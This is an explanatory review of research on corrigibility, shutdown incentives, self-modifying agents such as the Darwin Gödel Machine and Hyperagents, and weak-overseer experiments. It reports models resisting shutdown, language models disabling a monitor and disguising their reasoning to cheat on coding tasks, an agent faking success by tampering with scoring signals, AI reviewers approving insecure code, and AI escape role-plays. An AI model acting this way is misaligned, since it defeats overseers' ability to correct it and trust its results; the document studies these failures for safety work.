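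Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has an incentive to resist correction or shutdown. They reject the idea of penalising an agent for deceiving people, blocking the shutdown button or building successors without one, because the agent would still have a reason to resist and would look for ways of doing so that the penalties did not cover.

### Indifference to the button

If developers reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, it will try to prevent the press when the reward is too small and cause it when the reward is too large, perhaps by behaving so alarmingly that people rush to the button. Even a perfectly chosen reward would soon be wrong, because after some good luck the agent would expect to gain more from staying on.

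Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it did not care whether the explosion happened. The technique of the same name is meant to produce this indifference by compensating the agent for being shut down.

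Soares and colleagues analyse one version. Let N be what the agent expects to achieve by its normal goal if nobody presses the button. Let S be how well it expects the shutdown to go if somebody does, measured by a separate utility function that rewards safe shutdown. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a compensation of N − S on top of S, so it expects

S + (N − S) = N

The agent expects N whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any of N to influence whether someone does. The compensation is fixed before the agent's last decision, so once someone has pressed the button, the agent can do better only by shutting down well.

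But this agent has no reason to make its successors obey the button. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the software that will run heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop on command would take a little extra work and reduce N from 100 to 99. S is 0 if the machines can stop and −1,000 if they can't, because a shutdown would then leave them running out of control. With the stopping code, the agent's compensation is 99, so it expects 0 + 99 = 99 if someone presses the button. Without the code, its compensation rises to 1,100 and it expects −1,000 + 1,100 = 100, so it leaves the code out.

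Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would build a successor that ignores the shutdown button if making it obey took any extra work, however little, and however terrible the shutdown. The compensation that stops the agent from fighting the button also makes up for any harm caused by a successor that ignores it. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code.

The agent also plans as if the button will stay unpressed. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent would still assume that the button will stay unpressed, which now requires the coin to land heads, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent like this might arrange its own shutdown whenever it gets a bad outcome.

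According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors, but it makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which leads them to accept bad gambles. Carey adds that a simple form of indifference fails if the agent can gain anything by getting rid of the button, for example by using its parts for something else.

None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all five requirements. They also doubted whether the requirements were clear enough. An agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

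### Agents that decline to compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to show exactly why the problem is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem he proved in 2024 about an agent that can prevent a button press, cause one, or leave the button alone. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and do not depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent prefers a higher chance of a better outcome and plans by working backwards from its last decision.

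Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The assumptions are close to standard accounts of rational choice, and most agents could achieve more by continuing to run, so the theorem suggests that a competent agent will usually interfere with its button. Nobody has shown that trained models satisfy the assumptions, but developers could hardly rely on a model being too confused to resist shutdown.

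The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. Indifference is one way of having no preference, but a small improvement to either option is enough to end it. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds ten pounds to the salary. Someone else may have no preference between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter, and still have none if one of the jobs paid ten pounds more. Philosophers call her preferences incomplete because she doesn't rank the two jobs at all, even as equals.

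Thornley proposes giving an AI agent incomplete preferences about how long it runs. The agent would prefer one future to another only if it ran for the same length of time in both. If it were going to be shut down on Monday regardless, it would prefer making 50 paperclips to making 40. But it would have no preference between making 40 by Monday and 500 by Friday, so it would not give up anything to gain the extra days. Designers would not have to make earlier and later shutdown exactly equal in value, because a small advantage for one would not create a preference. Thornley and several colleagues have trained small agents along these lines in gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares.

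The proposal has to count a successor's running time as part of the agent's own. Otherwise, an agent due to be shut down on Monday would prefer to leave behind a successor that kept making paperclips. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that the agent may do its job less well, and that it may treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. When it compares futures in which it is still running on Friday, it considers and plans for only the cases where Monday's command failed.

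*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It treats shutdown as a game in which an AI helps a person whose goals it does not fully know, and requires that the AI always have a better option than blocking a shutdown the person wants. It concludes that uncertainty about the person's goals is not enough alone to meet this requirement.

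In a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, unfinished tasks led some current leading language models to resist being shut down. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites the study, turns any record of an AI's actions into a test of whether it accepts shutdown.

### Would a roughly corrigible AI correct itself?

These designs are all attempts to specify an exact condition under which an agent will accept correction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that developers might not need to be so exact. He imagines an AI that does what its overseer currently wants. Overseers want to be able to correct their AI and don't want it to mislead them, so it would accept correction, or switch off when someone pressed the button, for the same reason it did anything else they wanted.

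Omohundro treated goals about one's own goals as a rare exception to an AI's tendency to preserve its goals. Christiano expects such goals to be normal in powerful AI, because overseers care how their AI changes.

Christiano compares two AIs that are both slightly wrong. One has a distorted version of its overseer's long-term values. It would pass the distortion on to its successors, and it would become the overseer's adversary even if the distortion were small. The other wants to do what its overseer prefers but partly misunderstands those preferences. Even with its imperfect understanding, it would recognise that the overseer wants the misunderstanding corrected, so it would help to correct it and would build successors that understood better. Christiano calls the range of such AIs a basin of attraction, because an AI that starts anywhere inside it tends to move towards the centre. If he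 is right, a roughly corrigible AI would have a reason to build corrigible successors, which utility indifference does not provide.

Critics object that an AI could drift out of the basin of corrigibility without noticing any error. Suppose it is fond of its overseer's brother and resolves to help the overseer in everything unless she tries to harm him. The exception seems harmless and may never matter, but the AI has stopped being corrigible on one subject. Because the AI approves of the exception, it will not try to remove it.

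Another critic compares the AI to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. They can replace awkward software later, as long as the probe still receives their signals. If they upload instructions that break the receiver, they can never reprogram the probe again. An AI that redesigned itself would make many changes like these uploads, and a single bad one could leave humans unable to correct it.

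Yudkowsky worries that a principle that works in a weak AI could have extreme results when a far more intelligent AI reconsiders it. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle for it to reconsider. He also expects more intelligent AIs to be better at predicting what their overseers would object to.

A superintelligent AI would probably predict its overseer's objections well, but it could use that skill to deceive her. Christiano's argument needs an AI that cares about its overseer's wishes, and training might instead produce one that cares about getting her approval. It also needs her to have wishes about the change the AI is considering. An overseer who can't understand a redesign may have no view on it beyond a general wish to remain in charge, and the AI would have to decide what that wish implied. Christiano warns that corrigibility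 acquired through training could fail in unfamiliar situations. He has neither proved that the basin of attraction exists nor tested for it.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson takes almost any goal and constructs a corrigible version of it. The construction starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse corrections. This seems perverse, but an agent that can refuse for nothing will not spend effort on disabling buttons or hiding its faults. Hudson then replaces the goal with one that rewards each action as follows:

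reward = value of the action if the agent refuses corrections + δ if it accepts them

Here δ (delta) is a small bonus. Suppose a robot is heading for a target and must cross a square that may trigger an order to shut down. A button off the direct route disables such orders. Going straight to the target and refusing any order is worth 10, detouring to press the button is worth 9, and going straight but accepting orders is worth 6 because the robot may never arrive. An ordinary agent goes straight and refuses. If its developers forbid it to refuse, it detours to the button. With Hudson's reward and a δ of 0.1, going straight and accepting orders is worth 10.1, more than any other option.

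The new agent is also myopic, meaning it chooses whatever earns the most immediate reward and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect them. It can still act on long-term plans, because the immediate reward is a prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal over time.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests a correction, the agent serves the original goal as well as it would have without the new one. The proof requires that the original goal place no value on which goal the agent has, and that an action have the same effects whatever goal led the agent to take it.

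In a further theorem, which covers successors, Hudson penalizes the agent for building an incorrigible agent by more than it could gain from building one. The penalty supplies the incentive that utility indifference lacks, but the theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson does not say how to compile a complete list, but suggests that its first entry could be training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. A superintelligence could probably find ways of building a successor that nobody had thought to list.

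The theorem about self-modification relies on timing. The agent receives its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so any change it makes to its goal, or to how the reward is calculated, comes too late to increase that reward. This holds even if training gave the agent a somewhat wrong goal, provided that the goal is just as myopic as the intended one and agrees with it as long as the agent leaves its goal unchanged. The theorem would not apply if training produced an agent that cared about the distant future.

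Hudson's agent still has Carey's spare-parts problem. It would dismantle the shutdown button if it had another use for the parts, since it would not be doing so to avoid correction. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could prevent its own shutdown as a side effect in this way.

Hudson trained agents on the new goal in a gridworld like the one with the button. They mostly behaved as intended, while agents trained by standard methods almost never did. In another gridworld, agents picked fruit and could be given a different goal. Hudson's method came closest to the intended behaviour there, though large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well.

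Hudson also tested three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it saw that they intended to cheat. When they could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the new one. Their attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to almost none. They still cheated about 90% of the time, roughly as often as with the ordinary goal, so the new goal made them easier to stop but no more honest about the task. Hudson did not train a language model on the new goal or give one the chance to modify itself.

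### Five goals in order of importance

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate goals. In order of importance, these are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task well. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience or lying.

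Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the agent's best policy is always to ask the human and wait, however often she makes mistakes. This removes the weakness in the design by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but it means the agent waits even when acting would be worth more. In the earlier example, with the AI 99% sure and the human wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth about 35.6 and acting is worth 39. The agent also asks before every action, which would be very slow for an AI that thinks much faster than people do.

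Nayebi's other main theorem covers an agent that has learned the five goals imperfectly, acts over many rounds and can create further agents. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The theorem assumes that every new agent inherits the five goals, so it does not prove that the agent would choose to build corrigible successors.

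Someone might tamper with an agent so that its descendants do not inherit the values that make it accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent altered in this way will ever misbehave, for much the same reason that no program can check perfectly for harm. It is feasible to check such an agent over a limited number of steps.

The theorem about many rounds also applies only to very short-sighted agents. It involves several safety margins and requires each of them to be greater than

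2Wγ/(1 − γ)

where W is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the most the task can be worth, and γ is the discount factor. One of the margins is always smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. W is more than four times that weight, because it also includes three larger ones. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that meets the condition cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one.

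Even then, small errors in what the agent has learned weaken the theorem's guarantee more with every round. The upper bound on the probability of failure includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. If γ is 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the errors are minute. The agent might still work, but the proof doesn't rule out failure. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each of the five goals in current language models, but supports the design with proofs, not trained models.

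Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To show that people would benefit from the five-goal agent, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches it off whenever that would be better, given what she knows, than letting it go ahead. If she does not understand what the agent proposes to do, most of what she knows will come from the agent itself. It will tell her the truth, but she still has to work out whether to let it go ahead.

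## Programs that rewrite themselves after a proof or a test

An overseer who can't judge a proposed change might instead demand a proof that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite would help it achieve its goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design, and the self-modifying programs that people actually run rely on tests. In both cases people decide beforehand what will count as an improvement, and their ability to guide the program depends on whether it can change that decision.

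### The Gödel machine

The machine's software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and may do this badly at first. A proof searcher looks for ways to improve the software. It writes a program that would alter the software, then tries to prove that running the program now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the program. Otherwise, the searcher tries other programs and proofs.

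In the usual version, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step, t, until the end of its life at step T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step. The searcher has to prove that

u(rewrite now) > u(carry on)

Carrying on includes continuing to search, so its value already includes the benefit of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite today would raise expected reward from 100 to 120 but prevent a rewrite next week that would raise it to 150. Carrying on is then worth nearly 150, so the machine will not find a proof in favour of today's rewrite unless its assumptions are wrong. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available in this sense, provided its axioms (the statements from which its proofs start) do not contradict each other.

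People have to supply the axioms before the machine starts. The axioms describe how the hardware works, what the initial software contains, which events bring rewards, what resources each action uses and whatever people know about the environment. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the utility function. The machine can't overwrite the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock, but it can rewrite all of its software, including the proof searcher. It could spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware if it could prove that this would increase its utility.

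The machine could also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one was better by the old one's standard. It would therefore usually keep its goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine would earn the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, forever. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and do nothing but repeat that action. The people who wrote the utility function might be appalled, but the machine would have no reason to consult them. Once it starts, they can guide it only if they have written a role for themselves into the utility function, and nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to do that.

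The search for proofs could also take a very long time. The first proof searcher tries many methods of constructing proofs and gives longer methods a smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions, a method twelve instructions long gets about a trillionth of the time. A proof that this method could construct in one second might therefore take the searcher a trillion seconds, or more than 30,000 years. Schmidhuber expects the machine to speed up the search by rewriting the searcher, but it would first have to prove that the rewrite was worthwhile.

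The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and some improvements have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this limit, since he thinks people "cannot do much either" where no proof exists. But engineers adopt changes without proof every day because the changes worked when they tried them.

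### Trusting a successor that follows the same rules

The machine might easily prove that a faster version of a subroutine is worth installing, since the new version gives the same results as the old one. Replacing the part that makes its decisions is harder, because the successor will meet situations the machine has not considered. The machine also can't simulate all of the successor's decisions in advance, since a machine that could do so would already be as capable as the successor.

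Researchers at MIRI call the problem of trusting such a successor Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that people can't predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. The programmers of a chess computer that plays much better than they do may be unable to guess its next move, but they still expect it to win because they know it searches for winning moves. An AI would similarly have to base its trust in its successor on how the successor chooses, without knowing what it will choose.

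In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical difficulty for any AI that wants a proof before it extends this trust. They called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the AI reasons with a system of axioms and rules, T, and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule, and argues as follows:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
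2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

A person would probably accept this argument. But the AI has to prove each step in T, and it can't prove the second because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any system that covers ordinary arithmetic. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T can already prove P.

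For example, let P be "0 = 1". Since P is false, "if T proves P, then P is true" means that T never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about itself only if it also proves 0 = 1, and a system that proves 0 = 1 is worthless. Now let P be "pouring acid into the reservoir is safe". If T could prove that every action it proves safe really is safe, it could also prove that this action is safe. The AI can therefore prove that its successor's safety proof for an action would be correct only if it can already prove that the action is safe. This defeats the purpose of building a successor to work out things that the AI hasn't.

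The AI could give its successor a slightly weaker system that T can prove to be reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker one. With ten such systems, each able to prove the next one reliable, an AI that started with the strongest could have nine generations of successors, and the ninth could not approve another.

Löb's theorem does not prevent a person from believing that everything T proves is true. An outside overseer who believed this could approve any number of successors, as long as she checked that each one acted only on proofs in T. The AI can't approve its successors on this basis itself. But the overseer's belief in T is a judgement, and if it is mistaken, she will make the same mistake with every successor.

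An AI might also accept less than proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that a reasoner learns to trust its own later probabilities. The method needs far too much computation to be practical, but it suggests that the obstacle comes from requiring certainty. An AI trained by present methods does not require certainty before it acts.

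### Checking a proof without understanding the program

Finding a proof can take a very long time, but checking one is quick because every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A short program can do the checking, and people can inspect that program even if they could never have found the proof. A weak overseer can therefore reliably judge a much stronger system's proofs.

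The checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, so someone has to decide which conclusion to prove. The engineer with the coding agent could define exactly what it means to run every patch through the tests before submission, and require a proof that later versions of the agent will do so. She could not do the same for honesty. Even if she had a valid proof that the agent would never claim to have run a test that it hadn't, a later version could still mislead her about something else.

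The axioms can be wrong too. Assuming that a robot's brakes work, someone might prove that it will always stop before it hits a wall, but the proof no longer applies once the brakes wear out. A superintelligence could help people write better axioms and state more exactly what they want. They would still have to judge whether its statement captured what they meant, which a proof checker can't do.

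### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with tests. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for a different set-up, even if adding it seemed certain to help. The simplest way to find out is to install the tool and see how the agent performs.

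Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. It uses the parent's records from a coding benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to propose a new feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

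Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes the agents made to themselves included more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

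Two comparisons suggest that the design mattered. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent wrote all the modifications and improved agents couldn't modify themselves. The system also did worse when it kept only the latest version instead of an archive. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. An overseer who required every version to score higher than its parent would have blocked that lineage, so she would have to choose between a simple safeguard and a better result.

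The system could not change the language model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents, or the handwritten procedure for proposing features. Zhang and colleagues also set time limits and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments from which a program can't affect the rest of the computer. Because the agents changed only code and instructions, people could read every modification and trace which agent had made it.

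A parent agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. A Gödel machine would account for all the later effects of a rewrite, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine relies mostly on present performance. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine is meant to come closer to the original Gödel machine by judging an agent together with its descendants. This evaluation takes more of the later effects into account, but it is still limited to the abilities the benchmark tests.

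### When a score rises for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use their system to fix a fault in language models, which sometimes claim to have used a tool when they have not. One agent achieved a top score without fixing the fault, by interfering with the signals that the scoring program used to detect it. People could work out what had happened because they had a record of the changes, but they would have thought the experiment had succeeded if they had seen only the score.

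Even without cheating, a score can exaggerate an improvement. During the Polyglot run, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on at most 50 tasks, and the best agent solved 38.0% of them. It solved only 30.7% of the full benchmark, although the first agent's score was about the same on both sets. Picking the highest scorer from many agents partly rewards luck with the particular tasks, so the fairest measure is a score on tasks that weren't used to pick the agent.

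OpenAI later audited the version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used and said in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

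These problems don't explain the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%. The first and last agents used the same language model, so both could draw on anything it had memorized in training, and both were scored with the same faulty tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent, although those tasks had not been used in its evolution. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed only a small gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks compared with the first agent's 20.0%. The agents probably became better programmers, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

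### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve its agents but not the handwritten procedure that proposed what to improve. This mattered little when the task was coding, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get the same help with editing its code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system rewrite the improvement procedure too.

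In a hyperagent, a task agent does the work and a meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can read earlier versions and their results, and it decides what to change.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The first hyperagent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. After 100 rounds, the best hyperagents correctly predicted 71% of the decisions on papers they had not seen, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent that people had designed. In the same runs, hyperagents also designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the score on an unfamiliar version of that task rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When Zhang and colleagues prevented the meta agent from improving itself, the system typically still scored zero on the paper task and reached only 0.213 on the robot task.

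They then tested whether the hyperagents had learned anything general about making improvements. They took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve task agents for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the typical gain in accuracy was 0.63, whereas the original meta agent typically achieved none. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

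This is good evidence that a program can improve the way it improves, but the size of the effect is a little misleading. The original task agent scored zero at grading because it again failed to give answers in the required format, so part of the gain must have come from fixing the format. Given 200 rounds and the ability to rewrite both their parts, the original hyperagent reached 0.61 and hyperagents with prior experience reached 0.64, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience on other tasks gave the hyperagents a head start, but there is no clear sign that it improved their final scores.

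Some of what the meta agents invented would help a human overseer. They kept a record of scores across generations and wrote notes on what had worked and why. In one note, a meta agent wrote that the latest version had started to accept 94% of papers because the previous round of changes had overcorrected, and it proposed a fix. Accurate notes make a long series of changes easier to follow. But the meta agent can rewrite the notes and the code that keeps them, so an overseer needs her own records.

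In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system scored them or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues write that this restriction makes the experiments more stable and safer, but they also list it as a limitation. They have begun to experiment with letting hyperagents change how parents are chosen. They acknowledge that they haven't shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement, but they expect that such systems could eventually change far faster than people could audit them.

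### An unsafe habit that later versions inherited

A fixed evaluator protects people's judgement only if what it tests is sound. A compiler turns readable code into something a computer can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a tampered compiler that put the tampering back in whenever it compiled a clean copy of itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether a self-modifying coding agent could similarly acquire a fault that remained after its cause was gone.

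They tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and another system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. In each case they tampered only with the benchmark, so that an agent had to skip a security check to pass its tasks. Skipping it was reasonable in those tasks, but not in general. They then gave the evolved agents ordinary tasks where skipping the check was unnecessary and unsafe.

The evolved Hyperagents skipped the check in all 30 of their solutions in each of two runs. Hyperagents evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never skipped it. The contaminated agents usually still skipped it when the web connection was only a small part of a larger job. Their programs otherwise worked, so a user who tried out the code might notice nothing wrong.

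The original Darwin Gödel Machine did not acquire the habit. Its instructions told it to look for general improvements and avoid ones that suited only a particular task, and Roesner and Kohno could produce the habit only after changing those instructions. Even then, it depended on the language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not make the unsafe behaviour a default in this system, but it did in the other two. Testing a model alone would therefore not show how it will behave once it can modify the code around it.

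In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a committee of three AI reviewers examines every proposed modification. In some runs, all three explicitly endorsed the unsafe instruction because it raised the score. In another run, the agent described the instruction as bad security practice and proposed to weaken it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the original instruction stayed in place. The reviewers' objections in these runs were about complexity and testing. More reviewers of the same kind would probably have made little difference, because none of the three treated security as a requirement.

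Roesner and Kohno then continued to evolve contaminated agents on other benchmarks. After nine more generations on the clean benchmark, an agent from the modified Darwin Gödel Machine still produced insecure code in 28 of 30 solutions. The number fell only to 27 with a benchmark that tested security more broadly, but to 8 with one that specifically penalised the habit. The clean benchmark did not select against the habit, because an agent scored equally well with or without it. Going back to good tests is therefore not enough to undo the effects of bad ones. Someone has to know what went wrong and test for it, or restore a version from before it happened.

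These experiments used deliberately contaminated tasks, and not every fault that Roesner and Kohno tried took hold. The results don't show how often such faults arise by accident. But an ordinary benchmark can also contain a shortcut that its designers missed. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes found hidden answers in the files that came with the Hyperagents tasks. They reported the leak, and the developers confirmed it.

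### Safety over successive updates

Pu and colleagues, whose survey appeared in October 2026, divide an update into four stages:

1. Diagnosis, in which the system works out what it does badly.
2. Proposal, in which it comes up with possible changes.
3. Evaluation, in which it tests the changes and decides which to accept.
4. Implementation, in which it installs the accepted changes and passes them on to later versions.

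A recursive system applies the same four stages to its own improvement procedure.

In these experiments, agents diagnosed their own faults and wrote the changes. People influenced the outcome mostly at the evaluation stage, through a benchmark they had chosen before the run began. They did not approve each change. Reversing a change afterwards is part of the last stage and requires a record of which versions inherited it.

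A change can pass the evaluation and still do damage later. Pu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showing that this can happen without any contamination. Qi and colleagues took chat models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on ordinary, harmless examples of following instructions. The models then complied with more harmful requests. A developer who measured only how well the models followed instructions would have missed this. The study compared models before and after such training, so it does not show whether the losses would add up over a long series of updates.

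To detect such drift, Pu and colleagues want evaluators to follow a system through many versions. They distinguish three claims: that a particular change was an improvement, that later versions have kept the benefit and still meet the original requirements, and that a revised improvement procedure makes better changes than the old one. Evidence for one does not establish the others. To test the revised procedure, an evaluator would have to start two copies of the same version, give both the same budget, and let only one use the new procedure.

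Pu and colleagues found that evaluators have rarely checked capability, safety requirements and human intervention in the same system. Results from separate systems can't fill this gap. If one system improves quickly and another is easy to correct, it doesn't follow that anyone can correct a system that is improving quickly.

### What the program must not be able to change

Human judgement counts only if the program does not control the evaluator, including the test tasks, the rule for accepting changes, and the signals used to calculate a score. A program that could rewrite its own pass mark would no longer have to meet the one people had set. The agent that interfered with the scoring signals did not have to alter the rule.

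People also need an archive of earlier versions and a record of every change, neither of which the program can alter. Without these, they could not have traced the false success in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they would have no clean version to return to after discovering an inherited fault. The program must also be unable to change its permissions or the means of stopping it, because a program that could leave its sandbox could access everything else. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that the program can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Yang adds that the evaluator should use hidden tasks, and that the system should not proceed when the evaluation is uncertain or the records are incomplete.

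The people in charge must be able to change the evaluator even though the program can't. The agents never controlled Roesner and Kohno's benchmark, yet they kept learning an unsafe habit from it, and somebody had to notice the fault and write a test for it. An evaluator that people couldn't change would be much like the utility function of a Gödel machine, which preserves whatever people happened to write at the start.

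Many researchers would like the program to control more of its own improvement. Schmidhuber's proof that every rewrite is optimal depends on the machine being able to modify all of its software. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, imagine people only starting the process, after which models would generate their own training data and evaluate their own progress. They argue that human evaluation can't keep up with a growing system and that fixed benchmarks soon become outdated. Outdated benchmarks are a real problem because a test that every new version passes no longer helps anyone choose between them.

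A program could help with this without taking control if it proposed new test tasks and people decided which to adopt, as long as they kept some tests that the program had neither written nor seen. This process would slow the program down, and a competitor might skip it. The process would also work only while people could tell a good test from a bad one. Anyone can see that a program has failed to produce a file, but it took security researchers to recognise that working code was unsafe. A superintelligence might make changes whose faults no human specialist would recognise.

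## Experiments on weaker overseers judging stronger systems

Nobody can test whether human specialists would recognise the faults in a superintelligence's changes, because no superintelligence exists. But researchers can have a weak AI judge a stronger one and measure how the weaker one's accuracy falls as the capability gap grows. Such experiments make Conitzer's comparison with a dog measurable, because an overseer that does no better than guessing is as little help as the dog asked to choose between Japan and Turkey.

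### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it. They had language models play both sides of four games and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The ratings are Elo scores, which chess players also use. If the overseer's rating is d points above its opponent's, it should win with probability

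1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent therefore wins half the time, one rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap means voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

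They expected a model's rating in any particular game to stay flat while the model was too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model played perfectly. A simple counting game roughly confirmed this. Levelling off would help overseers, because a superintelligence gains nothing from its extra ability in a game that lesser players have already mastered. Checking a formal proof may be like this, since no amount of intelligence makes an invalid step valid. Engels and colleagues assumed no levelling off when they estimated how often overseers would succeed in the four games:

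| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Inspectors hardly improve, their opponents improve a lot | 10.0% |
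| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

These rates are calculated from the fitted ratings, with the overseer working through intermediate AIs where that helps. Debate has the highest rate, but at this gap its judge is barely more accurate than one who picks at random, who would be right half the time.

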